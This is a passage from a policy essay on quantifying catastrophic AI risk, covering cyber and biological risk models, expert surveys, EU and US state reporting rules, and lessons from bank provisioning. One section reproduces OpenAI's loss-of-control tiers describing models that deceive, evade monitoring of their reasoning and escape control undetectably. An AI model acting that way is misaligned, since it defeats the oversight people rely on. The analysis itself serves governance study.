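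Suppose a company tolerates a 1% annual chance of a major attack. Its analysts think that a model scoring 50 on the hacking test would create a 4% chance without safeguards, so the safeguards must remove at least 75% of the risk. For a model scoring 80, they estimate a 20% chance, so the safeguards must remove at least 95%. If the company's safeguards can remove only 90%, it has to stop development until it can improve them.

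The calculation also works backwards, from a company's safeguards to the risk it tolerates. A company that releases the model scoring 80 with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk has accepted a 2% annual chance of an attack. Campos and colleagues argue that developers set their tolerance implicitly like this, since none had stated one by February 2025.

The hard part is converting a score of 80 into a risk of 20%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts. For example, a panel could identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points.

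### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Many of them work at SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced the Campos framework. Each of their models calculates the damage to expect in a year:

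$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups hackers' methods into 14 tactics. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

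| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 45% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading to other machines | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the whole attempt succeeds | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Damage per success | $0.5m | $0.5m |
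| Expected damage per year | $36m | $97m |

AI raises no single input by more than half, but expected damage rises 2.7 times because the increases multiply.

Murray and colleagues took their figures for a world without AI from sources such as police data, security companies and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two public tests. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each input to the calculation, assuming that attackers had an AI model able to complete tasks up to a certain difficulty.

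Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten inputs and five levels of task difficulty, each expert had to make 50 such judgements. They then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and revised their estimates, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Because this takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios and told it to answer as five imaginary experts.

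A computer program then fitted a distribution to each answer. For quantities such as damage, it used a curve whose mean depends on the lowest possible value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest possible value *b*:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

If damage per attack could range from $0.1m to $5m and is most likely to be $0.5m, the mean is about $1.2m. The possibility of a very expensive attack more than doubles the damage figure used in the calculation.

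The distributions go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. Here the test scores feed into the inputs, and each step in the attack depends on the step before. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for every input, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of expected annual damage.

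In each round, the program takes all its values from the same expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attackers and their success rate, while another thinks it will multiply both by ten. Half the rounds then give a fourfold increase in successful attacks and half give a hundredfold increase, for a mean of 52. If the program instead picked an expert at random for each value, only a quarter of the rounds would give the hundredfold increase, and the mean would fall to 36. The result would understate how much the experts disagree.

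### How far the estimates spread

Murray and colleagues ran the models for the best AI systems of 2025, which completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a system that could reliably do every task in both. The 2025 systems increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing, and the stronger system increased it further. The distribution also grew wider in nearly every scenario as AI became more capable. The results for the stronger system are probably more relevant now, given Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system in 2026.

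For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts' distribution was so lopsided that at least three-quarters of the simulated results were below the mean. As in the biology example with three views, a developer could pass a threshold using the median and fail it using the mean.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The explanation in the language model's output was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also traced the fall to the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI. In the damage example, lowering the highest possible value from $5m to $1m reduces the mean from about $1.2m to $0.5m, even though the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from greater confidence in the estimates.

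Human experts and the language model both assessed one scenario, and their probabilities for it were within 6% of each other on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities such as damage or the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The estimates for the eight scenarios that only the language model assessed may therefore understate the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

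### Phishing as a test case for thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks to set thresholds for hacking in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They object that developers currently treat a model as safe just below a cyber threshold and dangerous just above it, and define the threshold with words such as "meaningful". OpenAI suggested a numerical test in an early version of its framework, based on whether a model more than doubled productivity on key hacking tasks, but later removed it.

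The example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to reveal a password or open a harmful file. In the network, the probability that an employee opens a malicious email depends on how well the AI model writes, how skilled the attacker is, how many messages the defences catch and how fast the defenders adapt.

The evidence they collected shows why the calculation should include defences. In one experiment, recipients clicked on 54% of automated AI phishing emails, about the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails. If attackers sent 10,000 AI-written emails and a filter stopped 97.25% of them, recipients would click on about 149 of the remaining 275, compared with 33 at the ordinary rate. If the filter stopped only 90%, they would click on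 540. A test of how well the AI model writes can't distinguish between the outcomes of 149 and 540 clicks, because only the filter differs.

A Bayesian network can also update its probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker is using AI, and an employee then clicks on one of the attacker's emails. With the click rates above, the probability that the attacker is using AI rises to:

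$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.54}{0.2 \times 0.54 + 0.8 \times 0.12} = 53\%$$

Jackson and colleagues present the phishing network as an illustration and do not calculate the probability of crossing a threshold. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities that such a network needs. They also warn that a network needs regular maintenance as attackers change their methods, and that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against.

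### Estimates of biological risk

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modelled epidemics started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti compared current conditions with a future in which AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan.

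| | Without the new AI capabilities | With them, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic (median) | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year (median) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Readers can compare these results with any limit. If society tolerated a 1% annual chance of such an epidemic, the probability that the risk exceeds that limit would be somewhat above 5% without the new capabilities and about 50% with them. The table's median also understates the mean. Righetti gives a 5% chance that expected deaths exceed 305,000, so the mean must be at least 22,000, compared with a median of 14,000.

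Righetti calculates that the additional 12,000 deaths per year, valued at about $100 billion, would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is close to Righetti's result, but reviewing the analysis may have influenced their answers.

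In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked directly for the overall risk, which they defined as the probability that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

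The survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept model weights private and protected their models against misuse, and major economies required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The Campos framework needs this kind of relationship between capabilities, safeguards and risk, although an AI developer controls only some of the measures.

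The institute's summary gives a margin of error for each median, which reflects how precisely the survey measured the middle answer, not how much the experts disagreed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a separate survey of 77 forecasters that shows how large the disagreement can be. The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

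The two surveys are hard to reconcile. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the laboratory test, so the first survey implies a risk nearer 1.5%. The forecasters in the second survey answered after that and still gave 0.3%. They were a different group, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the answers need not match. But the difference may also mean that people change their minds less after a test result than they predict they will.

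### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying averages can understate the risk of an attack, as it can with Anthropic's three misalignment factors. Suppose half of all companies have weak security, and an attack has four steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time against weak companies and 10% of the time against the others. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. The true success rate for the whole attack is about 33%, because an attacker who picks a weak company will probably complete every step.

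Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. An expert who did this correctly would give the second step 82%, since an attacker who has completed the first has probably found a weak target. Linking the estimates to test scores also helps, because better AI may raise the chance of success at several steps at once.

That is sound in principle, but it requires experts to do difficult reasoning in their heads, and some struggled with easier tasks. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, which they had apparently ignored. The sequence of steps also doesn't capture all the dependence. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that a higher success rate may attract more attackers.

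### Experts with the same blind spots

Averaging several experts' answers helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If each expert's typical error is *σ*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is:

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging nine experts' estimates reduces the typical error by two-thirds if their errors are unrelated, but by only a quarter if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging even a thousand experts' estimates would reduce the typical error by just 29%.

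The biology surveys suggest that forecasters do share errors. Most people in the first survey expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so within months. Forecasters in the second survey instead overestimated how much AI would help in practice. They predicted the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

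Specialists made this error too. The median virologist predicted 40% for the group with AI, while the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated performance in laboratory work, so raising or lowering every estimate would not correct their errors.

Structured discussion is supposed to expose such errors, and the modellers also ask for written reasons so that others can challenge them. But discussion can also lead experts to agree without becoming more accurate. After the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. They were presumably responding in part to the trial results, but they may also have been conforming to the group.

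### Checking estimates of rare events

There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics that could show whether the annual risk is closer to 0.3% or 1.5%, and waiting for one would take too long. Even 20 years without such an epidemic would be likely at either risk, with a probability of 94% at the lower and 74% at the higher.

The modellers reply that nuclear engineers also use expert judgement where data are scarce, and that people can check parts of a model even when they can't check the final answer. The laboratory trial, for example, tested one part by measuring how much AI helped novices with a specific set of tasks. When Parry and colleagues resurveyed 65 of the forecasters, 26 had lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because novices' laboratory skill is one of many things that determine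 the risk.

The forecasters who best predicted the trial's results had given a lower median risk before seeing them, 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. They still disagreed about the part of the risk that researchers could not measure. A trial also tests only the AI models available at the time, whereas Murray and colleagues want estimates for models that do not exist yet.

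Cyberattacks are better suited to this kind of checking because they happen all the time. Researchers could compare a model's predictions with the number of ransomware attacks and the losses in the following year. Jackson and colleagues propose a similar test, in which a network must predict new incidents from information available beforehand. The records are incomplete because attackers hide their failures and companies often hide successful attacks, but researchers could still use them to detect an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten.

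### False precision

A figure such as 1.0% looks like a measurement, even when it comes from a series of guesses. If a newspaper or a regulator repeats it without the range of 0.15% to 13%, readers will think the estimate is far more certain than it is.

Righetti and Murray et al. reply that numbers make disagreement easier to locate. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may not realise that their estimates differ by a factor of 50. If they fill in the same model, they can find the step on which they disagree. Righetti published an online calculator so that readers can replace any of the assumptions. This is a strong answer to anyone who prefers labels, because a label relies on the same guesses without showing them.

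The distributions from Murray and colleagues do less to address the worry that the range is too narrow, because they cover the experts' doubts about each input but not model uncertainty. The models leave out new defences and assume that attackers can get round an AI developer's safeguards, which probably makes the estimates too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which probably has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

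Murray and colleagues think the numbers are still useful for comparisons, such as which kind of attack deserves the most attention. That would work if the errors were similar in every scenario. But the language model's narrow ranges lowered the estimates more in some scenarios than in others, and human experts assessed only one of the nine. Before anyone relies on the ranking, experts should estimate at least a few of the other eight, starting with the two in which AI appeared to reduce the risk.

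## What AI law asks developers to report and who checks it

METR could review Anthropic's Risk Reports only because Anthropic let it. Laws have begun to require some reporting. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

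A developer of the most advanced models can meet its duties under European AI law by following a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the law. The code's chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls them "systemic risks" and requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

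### Four ways to report the same estimate

For each risk, a signatory writes scenarios of how its model could cause harm. It gathers outside evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews. It also tests the model and works out the steps that lead from the model to the harm. It must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.

The Code lets the signatory express this estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or "other adequate formats", in numbers or in words. The table applies the named formats to the three views in the biology example, using an invented death toll.

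| Format | What the company could write | What a reader learns about a limit of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "Moderate" | Nothing |
| Matrix in words | "Probability: unlikely; impact: high" | Nothing |
| Matrix in numbers | 0.01–1% a year; 1,000–10,000 deaths | The limit lies somewhere inside the range |
| Distribution | 60% chance of 0.01%, 30% of 0.1%, 10% of 1% | There is a 10% chance that the risk is above it |

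All four would comply, but the Code gives a worked example of each of the first three and none of a distribution, so companies that look to it for examples will find labels and matrices. Signatories must also use "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. As research on distributions improves, a regulator could use that clause to demand better analysis behind a label, but it would struggle to reject the label when the Code gives "moderate" as an example.

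A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of danger its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties in either case.

### Tiers and safety margins

A signatory to the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable using "systemic risk tiers" it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. They may also include risk estimates, but the Code doesn't require them. A developer could therefore calculate a careful distribution of risk and still base its decision mainly on a capability tier, provided it took the distribution into account and could justify the result.

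The decision must include a safety margin, but the Code does not set its size. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal all its capabilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and people getting around safeguards.

The margin a company chooses affects how often it will clear a model that later reaches a higher tier. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 80 on some test, and that after release, users found ways to raise the scores of the company's last five models by 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20 points. A 10-point margin, which would clear any model scoring below 70, would have covered three of the five increases, and a 20-point margin would have covered all of them. A company that picks 10 points accepts roughly a two-in-five chance that a model scoring just below 70 will later cross into the tier. Five cases are too few to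 estimate that chance well, but a reader who knew the margin and the five increases could at least argue about it.

If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again before going ahead.

### What reaches the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, receives a Model Report on each new model. The report must justify the decision to go ahead, describe the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The last requirement is a good one, and neither the ECB's published tests for overlays nor Anthropic's explanation of its move from "very low" to "low" included anything like it.

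The report must also give the risk estimates, compare the risk before and after safeguards, and include all the test results needed to understand the estimates. For each relevant test, the company supplies at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and how it answered, and more if the Office asks. The company must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The Office can also ask for details of the model's design, its safeguards and the company's main decisions.

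The Office receives all this unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Developers do not need its approval before release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 working days later. In the meantime, the company sends an interim version that gives its reasons for going ahead but need not include the risk estimates or test results. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the Office sees the risk estimates.

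The public gets much less information. A signatory must publish a summary of its report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and a high-level description of the results is enough.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Act, unlike the Code, gives the Commission enforcement powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers for breaking their duties under the Act, giving false information or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

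On paper, the AI Office can reject an estimate and enforce that decision, which METR cannot do. By December 2026 the Office had held the power to fine for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use that power. The ECB took about three years to move from its first questionnaires on overlays to binding requirements for individual banks. Outsiders may not find out quickly how the Office is acting, because the Code does not provide for it to publish its questions about a Model Report. Someone reading a company's summary therefore can't tell whether the Office has challenged the estimate behind it.

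Staffing may limit the Office more than the law does. The experts who led the drafting called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute copy of the chapter. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI research, because staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is meant to satisfy both the European Code and California's law. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

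OpenAI's document counts any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm as systemic, including a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. California's law uses similar figures but counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 500 would meet California's definition but fall below OpenAI's figure for deaths, though OpenAI's wording does not rule out smaller harms.

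Neither definition sets a probability. The law specifies how severe the harm must be but describes how likely it must be only as "material", so readers can't tell from the text whether a one-in-10,000 annual chance of 51 deaths qualifies.

The legal figures are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that worked backwards from harm to set its capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would expect those thresholds to fall too. But OpenAI's barely moved. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 of the new framework closely matches the old High level and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. A Tier 1 model may already give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations". OpenAI does not explain in the published framework why such help could not contribute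 to a billion-dollar attack, though perhaps it could show that such an attack needs a more capable model.

The tiers for loss of control are newer, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

| Tier | Ability | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but less well than an expert | Deceives only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
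| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

The Code calls for measurable tiers, but a model in Tier 3 is by definition capable of hiding that it belongs there. OpenAI partly addresses this by counting a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models, including Astra, as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. For deception, developers would have to rely almost entirely on the second rule, because they may never get direct evidence.

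The framework has two other gaps. First, it gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them for all four of its named risks. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand. Second, the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the May framework has no cyber tier above Tier 3. This became a gap in September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, because a model at that level also fits Tier 3.

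OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks, but the framework contains no probabilities, and OpenAI says in it that it uses the tiers to estimate risk.

### Whether anyone in the states checks the estimate

The three American state laws are very similar. All cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and use the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Each developer must publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds it has chosen.

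California's SB 53, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. It prescribes no format, so a developer could report the risk simply as "low". Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a further summary, normally every three months, of risks from their internal use of models. The law requires that office to review reports of safety incidents but not the risk summaries.

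The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same summaries. It creates an office to carry out the law inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This office too must review incident reports and has no stated duty to review estimates. But it can make rules, which could include "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

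Illinois goes furthest by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under SB 315. Neither of the other two states requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A 2025 draft of California's law, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required annual audits from 2030.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and must have access to technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.

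The law does not require the audit report to cover whether the risk estimate is right, but two passages suggest an auditor might have to look at it anyway. The section that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, it exempts anything said reasonably and in good faith, and it would be very hard to prove that an estimate of "low" was false. The Illinois General Assembly also asks for audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" when it describes federal rules that could replace its own.

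Such an audit would probably catch some problems but could miss others, as two examples from Anthropic show. An auditor testing internal controls has a good chance of finding that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover 50,000 contractors. An auditor testing compliance could easily pass the staff survey that METR criticised, because Anthropic did carry out an assessment and publish the result. METR was judging the estimate itself when it complained that the evidence did not support the conclusion.

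| Law | Who sees more than the published summary | Must anyone examine the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office, nearly unredacted | No, but the AI Office can |
| California SB 53 | Emergency services office, for internal use of models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Financial services department, for internal use of models | No, though the office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, from 2028 | Only compliance and controls, on the plainest reading |

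The state laws may also discourage precision. In New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An attorney general could much more easily prove that a company broke a promise to keep mean annual risk below 0.1% than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A lawyer drafting a framework would still choose the vaguer wording even though the fines are small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company covered.

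### Government testing before release

Federal officials can learn some things that state officials can't. The US government's AI testing centre gets access to some new models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. The centre's staff can test a model directly instead of relying on the developer's summary, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company's testers may lack.

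This helps most with the capability part of an estimate. If a developer's tests miss a model's hacking skills, a second team may find them while there is still time to add safeguards. But capability is only part of the risk, and no test of the model would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers. Access alone also doesn't give the public an estimate. It would not replace an Illinois audit either, because Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute requires both incident reports and independent audits.

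### Who should set the limit and the format

The best argument for a public limit on risk is that separate company limits don't cap the total. If ten companies each kept their risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1% a year, ten times what each company had announced. No single developer can limit the total risk, and an agreement among developers could not bind a newcomer. A public limit would also be harder to rewrite just as a company's model approached it.

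Europe's compute threshold, however, shows the difficulty of setting a legal limit. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Code's drafters wrote it for 5 to 15 companies, but by the time they finished, they were citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asking the Commission to raise it or find a better measure. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be harder to apply, because operations can be counted, while experts' estimates of that probability differ 200-fold. It would also give developers a much stronger reason to understate their estimates, as banks did when their own default estimates began to determine how much capital they had to hold.

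Requiring a common reporting format is easier for the state than setting a risk threshold, because officials can make a company show its uncertainty without deciding how much risk is tolerable. California's legislature seems to have wanted something like this, since it declared that "standardized" reporting was necessary, but the law it passed lets each developer choose its own format.

Industry groups object to detailed rules. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the Californian bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. That criticism doesn't fit SB 53's reporting rules very well, since they let companies choose both the thresholds and the format, and OpenAI covers California and the EU with one 20-page document. The criticism would be stronger against a rule requiring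 companies to report a distribution, because the methods for producing one are immature and companies might make up the probabilities. The Code's drafters tried to avoid locking in a poor method by letting companies use alternatives that work at least as well, and they advised the Commission to review the text regularly, such as every two years.

New York is the state most likely to test these arguments. Its new office could probably require a format under its existing rule-making power. A bill in the New York State Senate, still in committee in May 2026, would go further and order the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The standards would be meant to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", so the office would have to decide what level is unreasonable.

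## What carries over from banks to AI safety frameworks

The eight cases below differ less in how people make an estimate than in what happens to it afterwards.

| Case | Published result | Who sets the weights | Record of adjustments | Check against outcomes | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 9 provisions, as at Lloyds | One provision, plus the total under each scenario | The bank | Overlays with amounts | Good for default rates, poor for scenario weights | Bank supervisor |
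| Provisions in the 2020 pandemic | One provision | The bank | Overlays, unevenly disclosed | Poor, because state support prevented defaults | Bank supervisor |
| Overlays in the ECB's review | Part of the provision | The bank's managers | Reasons given to the ECB, often thin | Only if the feared event happens | ECB |
| Banks' own risk models, as at JPMorgan | One loss figure or default probability | The bank's modellers | Model changes, not always announced | Good | Senior managers and supervisor |
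| Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic | Crossed, not crossed or "cannot rule out" | Nobody, as there are no weights | Revised policies | Partial for capability, almost none for harm | The company's own leaders and board |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | A grade in words | Nobody, as there are no weights | An explanation without a size | Almost none | Nobody outside, though METR can publish its disagreement |
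| Outside estimates of cyber and biological risk | A distribution | Experts, or a language model imitating them | Changes to open assumptions | Some inputs only | Nobody |
| European code and US state laws | Any format the company chooses | The company | Reports to officials, mostly unpublished | Almost none | EU AI Office |

In seven of the eight cases, the firm that gains from a low figure also produces it. The exception is the outside estimates, and no release decision depends on those. Banks are protected by a steady supply of outcomes and a supervisor that uses its power to demand changes, and AI developers mostly lack both. The ECB went back to the same banks a year after its first review, partly to measure whether its supervision was working. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about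 the report.

### Loans default in their thousands

A bank that predicts 2% of 10,000 similar borrowers will default within a year expects 200 defaults. Luck with individual borrowers would rarely move that count by more than about 30. If 300 default, the bank learns within a year that its estimate was wrong or that the economy has worsened.

The evaluators in the biology example get no such lesson. Their mean of 0.136% a year implies one mass-casualty event in about 735 years. If ten years pass without one, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on their worst view, a risk of 1% a year, only slightly:

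$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99^{10}}{0.6 \times 0.9999^{10} + 0.3 \times 0.999^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10}} = 9.2\%$$

With a starting weight of 10%, it would take 52 years without an incident to bring the mean below the 0.1% limit, and the model will no longer be in use by then.

Nuclear engineers have much more experience and still can't settle their estimates this way. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, count one core-damage accident at an American light-water reactor, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. That record suggests a frequency of roughly 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, whereas plants' own assessments average about 5 in 100,000. The chance of seeing exactly one accident is 36% at the higher rate and 16% at the lower, so the record only weakly favours the higher. Siu and colleagues also object that reactors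 differ from one another and have improved since the accident. AI models change much faster than reactors.

Banks' scenario weights are as hard to test as the evaluators' weights, and the ESRB (2023) acknowledges that banks lack data for averaging losses over several scenarios. AI developers therefore have little use for banks' statistical tests, but they can copy how banks disclose untestable judgements and how supervisors question those judgements.

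A developer can also publish forecasts that can be checked within months. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company could publish a 90% range for that speed-up before each new model and compare it with the measured figure six months later. If four of ten results fell outside their ranges, the company would almost certainly be overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would miss that often only about 1% of the time. A bad record on research speed would be a reason to distrust the company's narrow ranges elsewhere, though a good record wouldn't prove that it judges catastrophes well.

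### The average and the tail

A provision covers a bank's average loss. Catastrophic AI risk is more like the rare, very large losses that a bank's capital is meant to absorb.

The capital rules don't let a bank decide how bad a year to prepare for. The bank estimates its average probability of default, *PD*, and the Basel Committee's formula converts this into the probability in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse:

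$$PD_{\text{bad year}} = N\left(\frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R} \times G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)$$

*N* is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, *G* is its inverse, and *R* measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. With *R* at 0.16, a default probability of 2% rises to about 19% in the bad year. If the bank loses 40% of each loan that defaults, the expected loss on €100 million of loans is €0.8 million in an average year and €7.4 million in the bad year. Capital has to cover the €6.6 million difference, before an adjustment for the length of the loans.

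An AI regulator could divide the work similarly. The developer would estimate the risk under each view, and the regulator would set a minimum weight for the worst one. A developer could still understate the risk under a given view, just as German banks understated their default probabilities under the Basel formula.

Bank capital has no equivalent in AI safety. A bank can cover the losses from a terrible year with money it held back, but no reserve held by an AI developer could undo a mass-casualty attack. So a high estimate of AI risk is useful only if it changes what the developer does beforehand.

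### Mistakes that can be reversed

A bank can release excess provisions, as many did in 2021, and can usually add more the next quarter if it set aside too little. Whether an AI developer can correct a mistake depends on how it released the model.

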